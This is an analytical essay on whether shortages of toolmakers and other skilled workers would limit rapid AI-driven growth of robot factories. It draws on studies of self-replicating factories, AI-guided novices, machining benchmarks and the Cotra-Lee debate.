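Even a little redesign would bring the shortage of skilled labour one doubling sooner, and redesigning half the work does most of the harm that redesigning all of it would. Using several designs at once does less harm than constantly replacing them. If ten companies each built a tenth of the factories to their own design, and each learned only from its own factories, total demand for skilled labour would be about twice as high as with a single design, and the shortage would come one and a half doublings sooner.

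A company can also limit the extra skilled labour a new design requires by opening the factories one after another. Later crews can then use what earlier crews learned, whereas the crews of 64 identical factories started on the same day would all meet the same problems at once. With staggered openings, 50,000 workers would be enough for about nine doublings even if every generation had a new design, nearly as many as if the design never changed.

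When skilled workers are scarce, a new robot has to be much better than the old one to justify new tooling. After five doublings, a copied factory takes 164 worker-years and a completely new one takes 500, so the same toolmakers could equip three factories of the old design or one of the new. A new design that raised output per factory by 30 percent would be a poor choice that year, although it might be worthwhile later. Companies would probably stop changing the parts that need the most tooling and improve the software instead, since software needs no moulds. Tesla and Figure have so far had good reasons to keep changing their hardware, because the early versions had faults that software couldn't fix.

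### Factories that copy themselves

The fullest form of copying would be a factory that makes its own successor. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents a detailed plan for one from a 1980 NASA summer study. A spacecraft would land a 100-ton seed factory on the Moon. Robots would spend about a year unpacking it, paving the site with melted rock and putting up a roof of solar cells. The factory would then turn lunar soil into 100 tons of machinery a year, enough for one copy of itself.

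If each factory built its own copy alone, the number of factories would double every year. The NASA team noticed that growth would be faster if all the factories worked together on one copy at a time, because each new factory could start helping sooner. By the team's figures, the number would then grow about 2.7-fold a year, doubling roughly every eight months. Building one copy at a time would also let builders on Earth learn from each factory before they finished the next.

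People would have to design and build the seed, and the team proposed to work up to it in four phases. In Phase A, a robot assembles a duplicate of itself from supplied parts, and the duplicate then has to assemble another. In Phase B, the robot also assembles other products. In Phase C, it receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and has to make the parts and the machines that make them. In Phase D, it starts from ore. The team expected Phase C to be much harder than assembly, and Phase D to be the hardest.

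Industry reached something like Phase A long ago. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc opened in January 1981, where robots made other robots, with a planned staff of about 100 supervisors. It lost money and eventually closed, but Fanuc tried again in 1998 with robots that could see and feel what they were assembling. These robots still need someone to supply the parts. Freitas and Merkle add that engineers have to develop and debug most robotic assembly processes separately for each product. Fanuc's robots had taken over much of the repeated work, but people still had to do the one-off setup.

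A self-replicating factory's closure is the share of its own parts and operations that it can supply without outside help. Early studies of manufacturing in space estimated that 90 to 96 percent closure was achievable. Engineers call the remaining 4 to 10 percent "vitamin parts", because the factory has to get them from outside, just as people have to get vitamin C from food. These are typically items such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

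These percentages are usually shares of weight, and a part's weight is a poor guide to the skill needed to make it. A factory could make its own frames, floors and covers, import all its bearings and gears, and reach 96 percent closure while other companies did most of its precision work. Freitas and Merkle quote the observation that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of microchips. As the factories doubled, their orders for vitamin parts would double too, and the suppliers' toolmakers and setters would have to meet that demand.

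A lunar factory would have to process much more soil to eliminate its last imports. Freitas and Gilbreath compare three lists of the chemical elements such a factory might need. With any of these lists, it could supply over 90 percent of its materials by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product. To supply everything, it would have to process 45 kilograms if it used only 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 if it used the 84 that American industry consumes. The team concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 percent might well be cheaper.

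Parts present a similar problem, because a machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later paper, puts the requirement for full closure strictly: the factory has to make every component of itself and every tool needed to make those components. The NASA team worked out when this process ends. If making each part requires, on average, m new parts, a design that starts with n parts grows to

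n + nm + nm² + … = n / (1 − m)

A list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 if m is 0.5 and to 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. People also have to build and commission each machine on the list for the first time.

Higher closure therefore means more skilled work on the first system and less on its successors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many skilled workers there are. If higher closure tripled the first factory's labour to 1,500 worker-years but raised the learning rate from 20 to 40 percent, a supply of 50,000 workers would last for about 19 doublings instead of 10. But a supply of 2,000 would run short after fewer than two doublings instead of three, because the first factory would use up most of it. A country with few toolmakers would do better to start with a simple factory that imported its difficult parts, and later add the machines to make those parts.

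On Earth, no single factory needs full closure. Freitas and Merkle point out that American factories, run by people, together already make more factories. They also describe Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, built from 1918, which took in ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and turned out finished cars. Both show that the physical side of closure is possible, but both depended on a large skilled workforce.

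The lunar factory's designers wanted it to supply all its own materials, parts and energy but, as Freitas and Merkle note, not necessarily all its own information, since operators on Earth could have controlled the machinery. By contrast, an AI-run factory would at first have plenty of information but too few machines to act on it. The NASA team also considered keeping a few people on site to deal with unforeseen faults, and expected some jobs to be harder to automate than planners had assumed.

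Carl Feynman, an engineer, has proposed a self-copying machine shop the size of a garden shed. An AI system would run the shop and ask a person about any problem it couldn't solve. Feynman says that each time the number of shops doubles, the number of these problems per shop has to fall by more than half, or the people answering the questions will eventually have too many. In the model above, that means a learning rate of more than 50 percent, the row in which skilled labour never runs short. Feynman hopes this will happen but says he can't prove it.

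Having people solve each kind of fault only once seems quite achievable for software, because a programmer can send a correction to every shop. It is harder for machinery. A tangle of metal shavings around a cutting tool has to be removed at the machine, even if another shop had the same kind of tangle yesterday. An AI system with a good robot arm could learn to remove it, and people would then only have to deal with kinds of fault that no shop had met before, though frequent redesign would keep creating these.

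### If people must still do one task in twenty

Binder has a different reason for thinking that a few tasks beyond AI's reach would do little harm. He argues that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because AI frees the people who did the other 19 to do that one. He expects someone to have worked out how to automate the last task by then.

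The arithmetic is correct if each task takes the same amount of labour and anyone can do any of them. Imagine an industry with 1,000 workers, 50 on each task. AI takes over 19 tasks, the 950 people who did them move to the last one, and 1,000 people now do the work of 50. Output can rise 20-fold. But if only a fraction f of the 950 can do the remaining task, output can rise by a factor of

(50 + 950f) / 50 = 1 + 19f

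Output can nearly triple if one in ten can do it, but rises by 19 percent if one in a hundred can. The calculation assumes that the newcomers work as well as the original 50. If they worked at half the speed, output would less than double in the one-in-ten case.

Toolmaking illustrates the assumption. The United States has about 155 million employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and roughly one in 2,700 is a toolmaker. If toolmaking were the only job left for people, the country could do about 2,700 times as much of it, provided everyone could do the work. If only today's toolmakers could, it could do no more than it does now, apart from overtime. The result of Binder's argument therefore depends heavily on how many people could do the remaining task, and hardly at all on the size of that task.

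The remaining tasks are hard to predict. They could be those that take people longest to learn, such as correcting a die by a few hundredths of a millimetre. But robots also have trouble with jobs that most people find easy. In 2004, when robots could already place electronic components well, Freitas and Merkle reported that assembly work such as routing bundles of wires was still largely manual. A former accountant could learn this work in days or weeks. If the remaining tasks were mostly like this, Binder would be right, and a shortage of skilled workers would hardly affect the expansion.

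Even if the remaining tasks took years to learn, freed workers, such as accountants, could start training at once. Growing 20-fold takes a little over four doublings, or a little over four years at one doubling a year. Training a toolmaker takes about as long, so the first large group of retrained workers would qualify at about the time growth reached Binder's 20-fold limit. But an economy doubling every year would need twice as many toolmakers after the first year and four times as many after the second, unless each toolmaker could get more done.

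## Whether AI can make up for missing skill in one-off work

AI could make up for a shortage of toolmakers by talking a novice through the job, doing the related engineering, controlling a robot that does the job, or helping one toolmaker advise many factories at once. The fourth premise of the argument for a slow start is that none of these will work soon enough. AI already does well at planning machining and at guiding people through procedures that experts have recorded. There is much less evidence that it can replace the hand fitting and correction that a first factory also needs.

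### Talking a novice through the job

The most encouraging experiment took place in a Harvard cleanroom, a lab with filtered air for making tiny electronic devices. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how novices wore goggles that filmed their work and displayed instructions over their view. AI models compared the video with a written procedure, worked out which step the novice had reached and warned of mistakes. The novices tried three common jobs: etching a surface with plasma, spinning a liquid into a thin film, and printing a fine pattern with light.

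Novices who had only the manual often hesitated, did steps in the wrong order or failed to finish. Those with the goggles did about as well as experienced users, and their films met the target thickness on the first attempt. According to Lin and colleagues, people normally need months or years of mentoring to learn such work.

However, the team had prepared the guidance by recording experienced users carrying out each procedure and matching the recordings to the written steps, so the novices were repeating jobs that someone had already done on similar equipment. In a robot factory, a setter could wear the goggles while preparing the first gear grinder, and novices could then follow the recording on the next hundred grinders. That might greatly reduce the skilled labour needed in later factories, but it would save little in the first.

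The Harvard system also helped with a job that nobody had recorded. Researchers used it to develop a way of making very thin, soft brain probes. When they had trouble moving a rubbery top layer onto the device, the system suggested another way to transfer it, and they made working probes. But these researchers had the skill to recognise a bad suggestion, which a novice might lack.

A much larger trial gave novices no expert preparation. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to grow cells, copy DNA and carry out other tasks over eight weeks. The participants received goals but no procedures, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Half of them could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, while the rest could use only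 the internet.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three main tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the other group. Too few people finished for this difference to show much. The AI group got further through the work and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of people succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.6 times.

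Some of the failures happened because the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things.

A one-off job in a new factory would fall between the Harvard experiment and the biology trial. The AI system would have drawings and manuals, and could watch the novice through a camera, but it would have no recording of an expert doing that job. Forethought's tenfold estimate for AI-directed labour relies partly on AI advice raising ordinary workers to the level of the best. The Harvard novices reached that level, but only in jobs that experts had demonstrated.

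Repair is a useful test of one-off work because faults vary widely. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), people followed AI-written requests to help a robot, for example by repairing its hardware or steering it remotely. Experts succeeded in 73.9 percent of 280 trials and novices in 57.5 percent of another 280. The table compares the novices' success with results from an earlier set of requests made by people.

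| Task | Novice success, human requests | Novice success, AI requests |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the robot remotely | 52% | 61% |
| Repairing hardware | 46% | 63% |
| Fetching an object | 36% | 41% |
| Combined maintenance | 59% | 64% |

Novices repairing hardware typically made one attempt at a connection when the request came from an AI, compared with four when it came from a person. AI may therefore explain repairs better than most people, which would help factories with few technicians. But more than a third of the novices' repairs failed, and a failed repair on a gear grinder could cost far more than one on a test robot.

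Someone also has to write instructions for each new product, which took skilled people a long time in wartime factories. von Arx, Schlafly and Fuge (2026), in *End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans*, generate an assembly manual from only the shapes of the parts. Their software takes the product apart in a simulator, reverses the order, and uses AI models to choose the tools and write the text. On 136 products of 5 to 30 parts, its plans took 35 percent less simulated assembly time than those of a simpler planner.

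In a separate test, the software chose the right tool for 88.6 percent of steps. If mistakes were independent, a 20-step manual would have only about a 9 percent chance of naming every tool correctly. These mistakes are less serious than they sound, because a worker would usually notice a wrong screwdriver. The bigger problem is that no people built anything from the manuals. Von Arx and colleagues had a simulator and an AI model judge the results. The shape of a robot joint also doesn't show how far to tighten its bolts or how freely it should turn.

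### Designing parts, programs and fixtures

Much of the engineering happens on a computer, so AI can take it over without needing hands. Progress has been fast, but in April 2025 the leading models still couldn't correctly plan the machining of a small brass part that most machinists would consider routine. Karvonen, an AI researcher who had machined rocket engine parts, describes the test in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (2025). Most of the models couldn't even describe the part correctly. The best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, planned to drill a hole where the clamp was covering the part, and overlooked that a long, thin part would bend or vibrate against the cutting tool.

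The models Andy tested in early 2026 did better. They had to plan two lathe jobs from drawings, and a program checked each plan on 30 to 50 points. They sometimes produced a working plan for the simpler part but never for the harder one. They always identified one of the available metal bars as too short to clamp, but their plans sometimes left out support for the far end of the part. Asking the models to review their own plans didn't raise their scores.

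By November 2026, AI systems could write machining programs that were nearly right for a wide range of parts. *MillBill* (2026) tests several systems on 100 parts from an online design library. The MillBill system combines a language model, which can change the tools and operations, with conventional software that calculates the tool's path and simulates the cut. The other systems in the table are language models that wrote the programs themselves.

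| System | Surface within 0.1 mm of the design | Surface cut too deep | Surface with metal left on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.0% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| MillBill without its language model | 97.0% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| MillBill | 97.4% | 0.5% | 2.1% |

Conventional software did nearly all the work in MillBill, so a factory might not need very advanced AI to automate this skill. Similarly, Fortune reports that the machining software company CloudNC divides the planning of a part into about 30 smaller problems, such as heat, vibration and the build-up of metal chips, and trains small AI models to solve them alongside conventional software.

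The percentages in the table measure how much of the parts' surface is correct, so a part that is 97 percent correct may still be scrap. A machine can remove leftover metal with another pass but can't put back metal it has cut away. The 0.1 mm tolerance is also a hundred times looser than the one micrometre that a cycloidal gear disc requires. When *MillBill* tightens the tolerance to 0.05 mm, both MillBill and GPT-6 Astra score about 90 percent.

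These scores come from a cutting simulation that ignores clamping, bending, vibration and tool wear, which caused much of the trouble with Karvonen's brass part. A machinist would still have to find and correct such problems at the machine, but would start from a nearly complete program.

Mould design is another skilled job that AI can partly do. A plastic cover with a hook on the inside would get stuck in a simple two-part mould, so the mould needs an extra piece that slides out sideways. In *AIMold*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to design such pieces using more than 3,850 sets of moulds drawn by professional engineers. The model produces drafts for engineers to check. The AIMold software shapes the mould's hollow to match the finished part, so an engineer would presumably still have to allow for the plastic shrinking. Toolmakers would then polish and correct the mould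 as before.

AI can design simple fixtures too. *Fabrica* (2025) describes a two-armed robot whose software designs a tray for each new product. The tray has hollows that hold each part at the angle at which the robot will pick it up. A fixture that has to align a bearing to a few micrometres is harder, because someone also has to make it that accurately and check it.

In the spring of 2026, MIT had undergraduates use AI tools to develop a jet engine. *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026) reports that AI sped up the engineering substantially but that judgement remained "the decisive differentiator". AI might therefore let good engineers do much more work, but a company without good engineers would still struggle.

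Cheap engineering lowers the volume threshold and would also reduce the number of skilled people each factory needs. Suppose engineering made up 60 percent of a factory's skilled labour, the same as its share of the cost in the elbow-joint example, and AI did all of it. With a learning rate of 20 percent, the shortage of skilled workers would arrive roughly two doublings later. The delay is worthwhile, but toolmakers would still have to do the other 40 percent.

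### Robots doing the work themselves

Robots can already build some one-off products. Schlafly, Schaub and colleagues (2026) report in *On-Demand Robotic Assembly via Differentiable Geometric Part Repair* that experts usually need months to adapt a new design for robot assembly. Their AI system turns a written request into a design for a wooden structure and alters the parts until a robot can screw them together. It handled the screws successfully for 86.7 percent of 60 requests, about ten times the rate of earlier methods, and two robot arms built ten of the structures.

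This is good evidence that products made in small numbers don't always need skilled assembly. But as with SendCutSend's sheet-metal parts, the company or laboratory pays once for a simple process and then designs products to suit it. Wood and screws also tolerate errors that would ruin a gearbox.

General-purpose AI models are much worse at controlling robots directly. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had several models steer a simulated arm through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The best model completed 5.5 percent of the tasks, and some models completed none. The models did far better when they supervised a controller that developers had already trained to turn camera images and instructions into movements.

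Supervision still made the controller less successful overall than on its own. It lost most of its performance under older models, but came much closer to its unsupervised performance under the best recent ones. The strongest models also helped with tasks that the controller couldn't manage by itself. This result is more relevant to one-off work, since a controller is unlikely to have practised on a machine that nobody has built before. Berman and colleagues also found that newer models got further before they failed.

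The robot's body may be less of an obstacle. Binder notes that industrial arms have exceeded human precision and force for over half a century, but people had to program every movement in advance, at great expense. He also notes that amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers with no sense of touch, so a skilled person can evidently do a lot with a poor hand. But an amputee can still feel some of the load through the arm, and a robot would need sensors to do the same.

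A robot can also use different methods from a toolmaker. Much die spotting and scraping consists of finding high spots and removing a little metal from them, which a robot could do with a camera or laser and a grinder. Nikon's machine has already reproduced a small scraped surface this way. Judging by touch and sound whether an RV reducer's gears mesh properly may be harder to automate, because a developer first has to work out what the technician is feeling and listening for.

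Kitchen tasks and wooden structures are still far from setting up a gear grinder or finding out why a robot's knee keeps failing. A robot that could do either on unfamiliar equipment would be strong evidence against the fourth premise.

### Sharing a few experts between factories

If a novice with an AI system can do most of a job, an expert could watch by camera and help only with the rest. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) describes how an expert can see through a worker's smart glasses, mark the relevant part of the scene and give guidance while the worker's hands stay free. It suggests that an AI system should pass a problem to an expert when the system is unsure. It reports no results for this arrangement, but recommends measuring completion time, rework and the share of jobs done right the first time.

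If each novice needs an expert for 30 minutes of an eight-hour shift, one expert could support up to 16 novices, or more realistically ten, since some would call at the same time. Under the earlier assumptions about learning, a shortage would come about five doublings later if each skilled worker could support ten times as much work. Experts would also spend less time travelling, and some retired toolmakers might be willing to give advice from home.

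The gain is much smaller when the expert has to do the work. A toolmaker could polish a mould in another country by controlling a robot arm, but an hour of polishing would still take an hour of the toolmaker's time. Binder observes that remote control has only been worthwhile where a person couldn't be present.

Remote work could be useful later because recordings of it can help train robots. Developers already train robot controllers on recordings of people operating machines remotely, so a toolmaker who polished a few hundred moulds through a robot arm would also be producing training data.

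### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee's debate is mostly about robots and people in general, but parts of it directly concern skilled work. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to be able to sustain itself without humans within ten years. Lee puts the chance of this within 20 years at less than 10 percent, and his median estimate is 50 years. Cotra suspects that intelligence is the main limit on today's robots. Lee also worries about their hands, repair costs and durability.

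Cotra and Lee give very different estimates of how many people AI would have to direct by camera and earpiece because they imagine the work differently. Cotra pictures millions of robots doing most of it, with perhaps a few thousand people doing the rest. Lee arrives at tens of millions of people because the work left for them is so scattered. If robots do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there to do the other 1 percent. The same goes for work on telephone poles, in crawl spaces and in forests.

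Lee is persuasive about the number of people but says little about their skill. Someone who climbs a pole and follows instructions through an earpiece may need only a few days of training. An economy that had automated its office work could probably find millions of such people sooner than another 50,000 toolmakers. Lee hopes people would refuse to live like this, but their refusal would be a political limit rather than a shortage of skill.

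Lee's example of a chip industry that loses all its staff is more relevant, because the missing ingredient is knowledge. The first robot factories would be better off, because toolmakers and setters would still be available. An AI company could pay them to wear cameras and explain what they were doing, as the Harvard team did with its experts.

Cotra's first reply is that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable. That seems right for chip plants. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that a lack of trained people already makes it hard to expand them in America. The profit is less obvious for small trades. If 500 people in the world have a particular skill and each costs $100,000 a year, automating all their work would save $50 million a year, which might not pay for the research. The incentive would grow quickly once a shortage of those people was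 delaying robot factories, but the training would then start late.

Collier raised a similar doubt about the many suppliers further up the chain. Cotra answered that developers wouldn't have to automate each job separately. Language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time, because developers trained them on a wide range of text. She expects robots to learn physical work in the same way.

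The difficulty is finding the equivalent of all that text. Karvonen points out that programmers and lawyers leave detailed records of their work, while machinists leave mostly finished parts. Machinists don't document every decision because it is quicker to teach an apprentice in person. Andy is more hopeful about machining programs, and suspects that the world's machine shops have a huge collection of them on their hard drives, along with the matching drawings and inspection results.

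The skill missing from the records may be either knowledge or practice. For a thin brass part, Karvonen would sometimes start with a much thicker bar and cut it to its final diameter in one deep pass, so that the uncut metal kept it from bending. This contradicts the usual textbook advice but takes only a sentence to explain. Lee's machine settings are also easy to pass on once someone has found them. An AI system needs to learn such things only once and can then tell every novice.

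Polishing and scraping are different, because a person can understand the whole method and still do it badly. *Hand by Hand* (2025) notes that most AI teaching systems give instructions in speech, text or pictures, and don't let the learner feel the movement. It proposes an assistant that stimulates the learner's muscles electrically. A simpler improvement would be a camera that counted the contact points after every pass, so that an apprentice scraper could quickly see what each stroke had done. That might shorten the ten years, but the apprentice would still have to practise.

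### What trial and error costs

Cotra's other reply is that AI could learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. How long this takes depends on how long each attempt takes. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, so that success takes ten attempts on average. If each attempt means changing the settings of a moulding press and making another part in 30 seconds, ten attempts take five minutes. If each means making a new production mould in 13 weeks, ten attempts take two and a half years.

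The company could order ten moulds at once and have about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one good mould after 13 weeks. But this would take ten times as much toolroom work, so it is a poor solution to a shortage of toolmakers.

Real moulds rarely fail so completely. Toolmakers leave extra steel where they are unsure, so most corrections take days or weeks, and an AI system could learn to be just as cautious. But some mistakes are much worse. Karvonen caused thousands of dollars of damage while learning to machine, and says a single error in manufacturing can easily cost hundreds of thousands. If a large grinder crashed when every machine builder had a full order book, it might also take months to replace.

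AI can reduce the number of attempts by choosing them well. Lin and colleagues' system found the right settings for a film of a given thickness with 2 measurements instead of 12. If a company could also cut its mould trials from 12 to 2, and each trial took two weeks, it would finish in 4 weeks instead of 24. Moulds are harder, though, because how a part warps depends on its shape, the cooling and the plastic as well as the press settings.

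Simulation can replace many physical attempts if it models the problems that make those attempts fail. In the mould example, raising the chance of success of each attempt from 10 to 50 percent would cut the average wait from 130 weeks to 26. Karvonen considers simulation accurate for most machining operations but says many other manufacturing processes have no good simulator. In stamping, simulation seems to reduce die spotting but not replace it.

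AI systems have a large advantage over apprentices because they can share what they learn. If a hundred toolrooms each tried something different, all of them could have the results the same day. But robot companies would have few toolrooms of their own at the start, so this kind of learning would be slowest when they most needed it.

Robots could begin practising earlier, in toolrooms that already make moulds and dies for other industries. They could practise spotting on worn-out dies, where mistakes would do very little harm.
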